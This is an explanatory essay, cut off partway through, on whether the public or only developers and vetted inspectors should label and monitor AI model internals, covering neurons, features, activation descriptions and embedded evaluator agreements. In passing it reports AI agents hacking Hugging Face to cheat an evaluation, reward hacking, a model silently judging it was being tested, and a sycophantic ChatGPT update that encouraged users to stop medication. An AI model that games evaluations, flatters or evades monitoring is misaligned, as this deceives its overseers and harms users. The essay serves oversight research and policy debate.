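# Crowdsourced human monitoring of AI systems: the case for and against public annotation of model internals

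## What is inside a model that people could read and label

Crowdsourced human monitoring is a proposal for overseeing AI. Large groups of people outside the companies that build AI models would read what goes on inside those models, describe it in words, and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. It combines interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained model arrives at its answers, with crowdsourcing, which splits a large job into pieces small enough for strangers to do.

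Most of the debate concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until the predictions are good, rather than writing the rules by which it predicts. The internals of a model are everything that happens between the input and the answer, including the numbers it computes and any reasoning it writes out.

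### One sentence on its way through a model

The sentence "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should end with "Austin". Working that out takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if the model uses it, it does so internally. Anyone with a web browser can open this example in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a free tool that diagrams the path from prompt to answer inside Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

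The model splits the sentence into ten tokens, counting the colon, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then alters these numbers, which are called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares activations to brain activity because they carry the content of the model's processing, but nobody can read that content directly from them.

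A neuron is one of the model's built-in units, and it gives one activation for each token, so a single neuron gives ten numbers for the Dallas sentence. Suppose the ninth, on "Dallas", is 3.2 and the others are close to zero. The neuron might respond to Texas, to cities, to names or to the second-last word of a sentence. The number has no unit or label to show which. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 neurons, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues what the model answers when someone forces each neuron up or down. Ten tokens therefore produce about 4.4 million neuron activations.

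Annotators, the people doing the labelling, need context to interpret a neuron. Usually, software runs a large body of text through the model, records where the neuron fired most strongly (gave its largest activations), and shows them those passages. If every passage mentions a Texan city, an annotator can form a hypothesis and write a label, a short description of what the neuron responds to or does. The strongest examples can mislead, as *Announcing Neuronpedia* warned, so Neuronpedia lets users test the hypothesis on new text they type in.

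Even a good label for what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that pushes the model towards the name "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. An annotator would also have needed to see which words the neuron makes more likely. For the Dallas problem, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small sets of neurons in the same Llama model that carry out single steps, such as going from a city to its state. Adjusting those neurons could change the model's answer, which is much better evidence for a label than a list of matching passages.

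### Features, and whether they are needed

Neurons have long had a reputation for being hard to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. No short label describes such a neuron accurately. Many researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a pattern across many neurons, found by a second trained model, that is meant to represent one concept.

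Neuronpedia has a page for a feature labeled "references to the city of Dallas". The page lists the words that the feature makes more likely, starting with "Mavericks" and "Cowboys", two of the city's sports teams. It also lists the words that the feature makes less likely, but these are unhelpful fragments such as "icably" and "iltration". The feature is active on 0.031% of tokens. Neuronpedia also shows a Llama feature that promotes the word "capital", and another labeled "geographic locations and state abbreviations". A small OpenAI model wrote that last label.

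In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave short descriptions of neurons to a judge model, which then predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But they compared passages where the neuron fired with random text, and it is easier to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one than from one about Utah. Cammarata, who works at the same company, Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one mid-sized model have one main function. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

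*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models and found that, within a model family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation of a single token therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is legible.

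The answer to this dispute determines whether a labelling project should label neurons or features. Neurons are part of the model, so their labels refer to the same things as long as the model does not change. Features depend on the second model, so a team that trains a different second model gets a different list to label.

### Reasoning in words, and activations turned into words

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. For the Dallas sentence, the model might write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Anyone who can read can follow a chain of thought, so it is the easiest of the internals to show the public.

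A model's written reasoning is also incomplete. In July 2026 Neuronpedia described asking a Qwen model how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The model answered correctly without writing any reasoning, while a tool that reads concepts from activations ranked "spiders" first. Such omissions matter more in safety tests. When Anthropic checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, readings of its activations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude took the situation for a test, though Claude never wrote this down.

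Those readings came from a newer kind of display, in which a copy of the model is trained to describe an activation in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rhyme whose first line ends with a man seeing a carrot and having "to grab it". At the line break, before Claude had started the second line, the description already mentioned "a hungry rabbit". Claude then ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the edited text back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

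The same description referred to someone "wearing my white jacket", but no jacket appears in the input. An annotator can catch this kind of invention by checking the original text, but Anthropic concedes that an invented claim about what the model is planning is far harder to catch. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the standard training method makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported detail. The public can already try the method on two open models. On Neuronpedia's demonstration page, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a visitor picks a scenario and a word and gets a description, with a warning that it may be wrong.

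### Mapping, watching and rating

AI companies already pay people to grade their models' answers, but this job doesn't involve looking at the models' internals. A rater who sees the right answer, "Austin", would mark it correct even if the model had guessed.

Mapping means labelling the parts of a fixed model once, for later use. The annotator with the Dallas feature is mapping. The work has no deadline, so two people can disagree about a label for a month without harm, and the texts they read can be public. The work has to start again when a new model comes out.

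Watching means reading the internals of a running model to notice misbehaviour. The model is in use at the time, a late warning may be worthless, and nearly everything the watcher sees is harmless. Evidence that people can label internals well is therefore weak evidence that they can watch a running model well, and vice versa.

Good descriptions of a model's neurons can help with monitoring. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions, the texts that activate them and their effects on the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. However, an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, and software did the detecting without human monitors.

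For now, plain-English descriptions suit spot checks because they are so long. The method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so describing each token of a thousand-token answer would give a human watcher hundreds of thousands of tokens to read. Anthropic calls the method impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since adapted it to handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims.

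### What a scheme has to settle

Public annotation is open to people, paid or unpaid, whom the developer has not individually vetted. On Neuronpedia, for example, users can vote on explanations or add their own. The site suggests that anyone worried about privacy sign up with a throwaway account, which helps protect volunteers but also makes it easier for one person to vote more than once. A vetted inspector, at the other extreme, is an outsider who gets access under an agreement with the developer.

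The choice of model depends largely on who can get its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and read its internals without asking permission. Neuronpedia lists dozens of these models, including Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude's weights are private. Anthropic's staff read the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but the company gave the public the same kind of tool for Gemma and Llama instead. Labels for Gemma's neurons cannot simply be applied to Claude's.

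What people see also depends on whose prompts are used. The page for the "capital" feature draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from a public dataset, about 3.1 million tokens. A feature as rare as the Dallas one would fire around a thousand times in that sample, which is plenty, but one that fires once in ten million tokens would probably not show up at all, and rare behaviour is what an overseer most wants to find. Explanations of a neuron can also change with the dataset, an old objection that Shone and Dunlap revisit. Monitoring requires data from real use, which means other people's conversations. When Anthropic compared its tests with ordinary traffic, it used chats from users who had agreed to let their chats be used in training.

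Small choices about how to display activations change the labels people write. For one model trained only on Python code, Neuronpedia shows the strongest positive and strongest negative activations side by side. One neuron has strong positive activations on the keyword "for" and strong negative activations on the function "sorted". Someone who saw only the positive activations would write a label that described them accurately but left out the neuron's response to "sorted".

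Finally, mapping offers little guidance on what should happen after a flag, since a wrong label needs only a correction. A monitoring scheme needs someone who receives the alarm, checks it and has the power to act. At Anthropic, for example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. Researchers followed that lead into the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. An outside volunteer could have had the same suspicion, but would have needed the training data to confirm it.

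### How much there is to read

Neuronpedia is the largest test of public access so far. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of one small model, and for a time ran it as a game in which players wrote the labels. It now serves mainly researchers. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the site held more than 60 million features and concepts from 11 models, with over 50 million explanations. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. On November 9, 2026, the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models and 1.3 million "community explanations".

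At one minute per label, labelling 60 million features would take a million hours, or about 500 working years. Ten thousand volunteers could label them in 100 hours each, and the 8.6 million neurons in about 14 hours each. By these estimates a crowd could map a model of modest size, though they assume that each item is read only once and no label is checked. Automated labelling, in which an AI system writes the labels, must account for most of the 50 million explanations. Checking has not kept pace. The *Neuron Persona Library*, for example, sorted 884,736 replies using labels from a Claude model, and no human has checked those labels.

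No similar calculation makes monitoring look feasible, because there is always more new text to check. Neuronpedia limits each user of its programming interface by default to 120 requests an hour for plain-English descriptions, in order to share out its capacity (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Each request covers at most 16 tokens, so a user can get descriptions for up to 1,920 tokens an hour, or a few pages of text.

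Supporters of public annotation want anyone to be able to read and label model internals, because they think many independent readers will notice things that a developer's own staff miss or prefer not to mention. Others would limit the work to developers and vetted inspectors, who can examine the newest models without exposing trade secrets, private conversations or weak points to the public. A third group would leave the labelling to AI systems, which already do most of it and are faster and cheaper than people.

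## The case for opening the work to the public

Few people have argued in print for the whole of public annotation. Several have defended a part of it, usually while working on something else, and their parts combine into an argument with five premises:

1. Models have more parts to label than specialists can reach.
2. Everyone can reuse a label once somebody has written it.
3. A varied crowd notices what a uniform team misses.
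4. Outsiders have no stake in a favourable finding.
5. People affected by a technology should be able to inspect it.

The premises about labour and reuse concern mapping, while those about variety, stakes and rights would apply to watching too. The argument also assumes that the public can label internals well enough to be useful, which none of the five premises establishes.

### A game with too many puzzles

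When Johnny Lin launched Neuronpedia in 2023, he wanted a "Wikipedia for neurons" built by people playing a game. Each neuron was a word puzzle, and players voted for an existing explanation or wrote a better one. The first round covered one layer of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model. Lin hoped that millions of people would eventually play every day, as they do crosswords, and that AI companies would post each new version of their models as another round. He also wanted to interest the public in AI safety and lead some players into research, which the game could have done even if its labels were poor.

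David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, has made a similar case to researchers. His ARBOR project studies reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought, on discussion boards open to anyone. In the university's article *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*, Bau says the problem is "too immense" for laboratories to tackle separately. More than 30 people had taken part when the university published the article.

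But AI systems can also make up for a shortage of labour, and Lin's game already relied on them. OpenAI's automated labelling supplied the first explanations, and a model scored each new one by using it to predict the neuron's activations. Each score cost Lin about $0.24 of his own money, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, and later ten. Some players complained that they wanted to do more. At that price, scoring one explanation for each of Neuronpedia's 60 million features and concepts would cost $14.4 million, although AI has become far cheaper since.

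One player offered to carry on without the automatic score and let other players vote on the labels instead. The labour premise is more plausible as a claim about checking explanations, because no specialist team could read all the ones the site now holds.

Players did respectably against the automated explanations. But even before Lin turned the site over to researchers, he had found that the game's scoring can seem unfair, because a neuron, unlike a Wordle puzzle, has no right answer.

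### A dictionary that outlasts the model

In *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, a 2022 funding pitch, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed creating labels before anyone examines a model. He describes an interpretability tool as an interface between a trained model's unlabelled contents and something people can read. He suggested paying teams to build the readable side, a large open database of concepts and the relations between them, with "clear and unambiguous labels", that anyone could build into their tools. Separate software would then match entries in the database to parts of a model.

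In *Let's buy out Cyc, for use in AGI interpretability systems?*, Byrnes suggested paying the company Cycorp to release Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that its employees had spent more than 1,000 person-years entering by hand. A database can be less ambiguous than plain English because it can hold a separate entry for each meaning of a word, such as "friend" in the Quaker sense. The facts also offer a way to test whether a pattern in a model has been matched to the right entry. For example, Cyc contains the fact that air can pass through a screen door. If a researcher thought a pattern represented screen doors but the model treated it as something airtight, the match would probably be wrong. Byrnes left open how to run such a check.

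A database like this would avoid the main obstacle to reusing labels, which is that they apply only to the model they were made for. Someone would still have to redo the matching for each new model, but the definitions and facts would carry over, because a concept such as a screen door stays the same from one model to the next.

Byrnes had paid teams in mind, though, not a crowd. When the writer Gwern replied that language models could probably produce such a database themselves, Byrnes answered that he had assumed people would need to write hundreds of thousands of labels, and that he would be pleasantly surprised if they didn't. In January 2026 he marked the Cyc post as badly out of date. He still wants the database, but he thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that future AI developers would ignore it or gain little from it over a mediocre one. He also expects advanced AI to form concepts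 that no human has had, which a database of human concepts would not include.

Bau applies the reuse argument to today's models. With each new release, he told Northeastern University, laboratories "look at the same basic things over and over again", which is slow and expensive. Neuronpedia gives its work away to prevent this repetition. Lin advertised the open-source version as "Interpretability tools for absolutely everyone, for free", and a diagram on Neuronpedia's fundraising page, *Decode*, shows researchers, startups and AI companies copying the code and data and contributing improvements back.

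A company could do all the labelling in-house and publish the results for everyone to reuse. Reuse is a better argument for letting the public correct labels than for letting the public write them, because a mistake in a shared database misleads everyone who relies on it.

### What users notice

Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for what she calls "public feedback for AI". Her case concerns people's experience of AI rather than its internals, but it is the best-developed argument that outsiders notice things developers miss.

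*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which people report problems with a particular AI product. An administrator looks for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns trigger action. The paper opens with the example of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it overly agreeable. The updated model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release. Users trying very different things found it, and the company withdrew the update about a week later.

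In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of a Reddit forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers tested a monitoring method on the old posts and found that it could have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. In OpenAI's own usage figures, only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues, which made the matter look minor.

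The people posting described their own lives, though, and did not spot this pattern themselves. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of model that finds features inside language models, to pick out recurring themes in the posts. An OpenAI model then labelled each theme, so even this study, which makes the case for public feedback, did not rely on the public for labelling.

Much of Dai's argument about users' experiences does not apply to model internals. A user who reports that a chatbot told her to stop her medication knows something the developer may not, but an annotator looking at a neuron's top passages sees only text that the developer's staff can also read. Annotators can still contribute background knowledge. A Quaker might recognise that a feature responds to "Friends" in the religious sense where an engineer would write "friendship", and a nurse might recognise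 a group of drug names. For mapping, that is a reason to send each item to someone who knows the subject, which is harder than recruiting a crowd. Watching gains less, because a person watching activations, unlike a user who complains, has not already run into a problem.

A crowd also adds little if its members are alike, because they miss the same things. Dai and colleagues warn that Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Neuronpedia's first players were probably an even narrower group. Lin announced the game only on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and players needed an account on GitHub, a site for programmers. The game also showed players existing explanations before they thought of their own. Two players worried this would bias them, but Lin wanted to keep near-identical answers such as "banana" and "bananas" from splitting the vote.

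A crowd can find something new if even one member knows something the developer's staff don't, whether or not the crowd represents the whole population. Measuring how common a problem is, or whom it affects, takes a broader sample. In the early months of COVID-19 vaccination, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, among vaccinated patients. As Dai and colleagues recount, only a later analysis of reports to the US vaccine reporting system made clear that younger men were the group at risk.

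### Independence and access

An employee who finds that her company's flagship model is deceptive has a reason to ignore it, because the finding could hurt her employer and perhaps the value of her own shares. A volunteer has no such reason, but outsiders can have other interests. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, asked the US government for more interpretability funding and better access to models. McGrath co-founded Goodfire, which sells interpretability work, and another of the four, Sarah Schwettmann, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that audits models under contract. A volunteer who hopes to make a name for herself also gains more from an alarming discovery than from a dull one. Supporters of public annotation can reply that outsiders' interests differ from one another, while most of a developer's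 staff gain from the same result.

However, independent volunteers provide little oversight if the developer chooses what they see. If a company publishes 1,000 features from a model that has a million, honest volunteers could label every one correctly and learn nothing about the other 999,000. Dai and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for user reports. A company that runs its own reporting system has the fullest information, but it can narrow the system's scope or ignore the results. An outside body can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it knows almost nothing beyond what people report.

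Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a partial solution. This computing service, free for research, lets people examine large models without having a copy of them. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which layers to read or alter. The program runs on the same computers as the model and returns only the results she asks for. *NNsight and NDIF*, the paper that introduced the system, reports that many users can share one running model this way. Because the researcher chooses what to look at, the host can't limit her to a flattering sample.

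In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) presents NDIF as a middle way between closed models and published weights. He argues that closed models keep knowledge in a few companies and lead to a "lack of diverse perspectives", but that developers can never recall weights once they have published them. Even when weights are published, most academics lack the hardware and engineering to work with models that have more than about 100 billion of them. The US National Science Foundation pays for NDIF, and a computing centre at the University of Illinois provides the machines.

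NDIF was set up for open-weight models. For closed models, Bau and colleagues propose that developers keep the weights secret but let outsiders examine and alter the calculations while the model runs. They compare this to the web, where anyone can read the code that a site sends to a browser but not the code on its server. The developer could still monitor use and limit downloads, which would help protect the weights but also let the company see what its critics were investigating. Critics would also need proof that the model they were examining was the one customers use.

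These plans are far from opening the work to the general public. NDIF describes its users as researchers and students, and Bau and colleagues want the government to provide computing resources to "qualified researchers". Bau's memo also calls for "disinterested third parties" to host models, but their job would be to protect the trade secrets of developers and customers, and their neutrality would not make the people studying the models neutral.

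### A right to read or a right to know

Opening the work to the public requires deciding who counts as the public. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, considers several answers. One is the users of an AI product, whose conversations show how they use it but not why they use it or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask paid study participants about both, but the pay may affect who takes part. Typical academic studies offer up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Another is anyone who wants to report a problem, which makes the group self-selected.

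A labelling scheme would face the same choice about whom to recruit, and recruiting only users would leave out many of the people affected. For example, a bank can reject applicants based on a model they have never used, and a patient may not know that AI wrote the notes from her appointment.

Dai and colleagues base their moral argument on the consent of the governed. Citizens' consent to a government is ongoing, since they can object to what it does and withdraw their support. By analogy, people who live with an AI system should be able to raise problems after its release, and they "deserve" to have its makers take those problems seriously.

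This is a good argument for hearing people's complaints, but it less clearly gives them a right to read activations. A rejected loan applicant has a claim to know why the bank turned her down and to challenge the decision. A competent explanation would largely meet that claim, but millions of unlabelled numbers would not. People can also hold a system to account without looking inside it. Dai and colleagues cite Fairfare, which collects data on ride-hailing drivers' wages. Drivers used its statistics to organise, and the figures influenced legislation.

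*Experimental Publics*, a paper on public efforts to find flaws in AI systems, connects these efforts to a 1920s debate between the American writers Walter Lippmann and John Dewey. Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could master the details of government and wanted to leave them to insiders. Dewey had more faith in public discussion, but even he compared citizens to people wearing a shoe, who know best where it pinches, while the shoemaker knows how to fix it. By this analogy, users can report where a model causes them trouble, but reading its activations looks more like the shoemaker's work. The paper also distinguishes instrumental feedback from deliberation. A volunteer who labels neurons may give a company useful help without gaining any say in what its model should do.

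Some problems have no effect that users would notice, though. When Anthropic found signs that Claude took a situation for a test without writing this down, users had nothing to complain about, and somebody had to read the model's internals to find the problem. If only the developer may read them, a public right to results is only a right to the developer's summary. This is a strong reason to admit readers whom the developer does not control, but not a reason to admit everyone, since a small group of inspectors with full access might meet the same need.

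## The case for restricting it to developers and vetted inspectors

One argument for limiting annotation to a small group is that a model's internals mean little on their own. Suppose an AI agent's activations show that it is looking for a way into a server. This is routine if the agent is taking a security test, but alarming if the server belongs to a stranger. An annotator who sees only the activations can't tell which it is, whereas an inspector inside the company can look up the agent's instructions and permissions and read what it did next.

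In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were working out how to cheat on an evaluation. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

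METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a gap of this kind in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). When METR began testing, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models. Labelling model internals would not have revealed the gap, because it was in the company's monitoring practices.

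These examples concern watching. Someone who labels neurons using public text needs far less context.

Inspectors can also ask questions. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. It drew on this material again when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had leaned on a small survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. The dispute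 was about a survey, not model internals, but it shows that an inspector with privileged access can criticise a developer in public.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it prefers inspectors to full publication because some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A company can hold six named people to a confidentiality agreement, which would be very hard with thousands of anonymous volunteers. Inspectors can still leak or lose information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

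A small group is also easier to hold responsible for a missed warning. Apollo has agreed to assess specific claims about OpenAI's models, including that they have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. If Apollo endorses that claim and evidence of an attempt turns up later, it will be clear that Apollo missed it. When ten thousand volunteers each read a fragment, no one is responsible for what goes unflagged. For now, though, inspectors mainly risk their reputations. Transluce's published terms for its own work at OpenAI include no penalty for missing a warning.

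### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise that month.

Six METR employees have since started work at Anthropic. They have desks and company equipment, and can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026, in Japanese). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is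 in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, each on different terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. They will see selected released and unreleased models, copies saved at different stages of training, some training data, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).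 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It decides what to search for, within agreed limits, and can question saved copies of the model and read training transcripts and monitoring records.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how OpenAI tests its models for deception and manipulation, under terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment and controls its own report,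 though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish anything about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction because Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.

OpenAI can also request publication delays under the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors already included time to fix findings before publication. These terms are looser than those of a year earlier, when the contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything.

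### Goodfire and the reading of activations

Of OpenAI's four assessors, only Goodfire has announced that its main job is to analyse the models' internal computations. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs, debug them and work on alignment. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

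Goodfire's recent research suggests what the work may involve. In September it described probes, small detectors that read a model's activations for a signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating). The probes are efficient enough to run in real time, so software does the monitoring. The institute Ai2 reported that Goodfire had also traced unwanted behaviour in one of Ai2's open models to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Goodfire could do this from outside because Ai2 had opened up the relevant stage of training. OpenAI has not done the same, so Goodfire has to work from within the company.

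At OpenAI, then, the specialists in activations report mainly to the company, while the people who report to the public work largely from transcripts, test results and written reasoning. Goodfire also has unusual commercial ties for an inspector. Anthropic is one of its backers, and OpenAI considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

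### Access that the company can refuse

The most common complaint about these arrangements is that the company decides what its inspectors see. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She values these conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

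OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. But on December 4 EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

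SE Gyges, a critic of the whole approach, doubts that even Anthropic's more generous terms amount to oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank has no such power over its regulator. Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

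The inspectors' best reply is that they can report a refusal. If a company turns down a reasonable request from Transluce, Transluce will eventually disclose that in its report. This puts some pressure on the company, although readers still won't know what the missing material contained.

Opening the work to the public would not solve this problem, since a company that can refuse inspectors can also refuse volunteers. A law requiring companies to grant access could solve it. Europe has made a start, but its code of practice for AI companies calls only for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

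### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's first major assessment after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers could not check much of the reasoning for themselves.

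Redactions are sometimes lighter. In an earlier exercise, METR studied internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

An inspector can also expose a misleading public statement without releasing the secret behind it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR had read both versions, which the public could not do, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

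Volunteers would be worse off than METR here, because they could read only what the company had agreed to release. Someone with a right to the unredacted report would see more. At OpenAI, Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation that oversees the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, committee member Zico Kolter has said that the committee's requests for information have delayed a model. The group welcomes this but doubts that the foundation is independent enough, citing the events around the Hugging Face hack.

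A public regulator would be further removed from the developer. Companies that have signed the European code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, including any reports from external evaluators. According to The Next Web (2026), they must also supply five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a company from showing only its most flattering examples. A developer that chooses which features volunteers may label could be selective in the same way. The rule does not cover activations, but a regulator could also sample those at random.

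### Employees who may be afraid to talk

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

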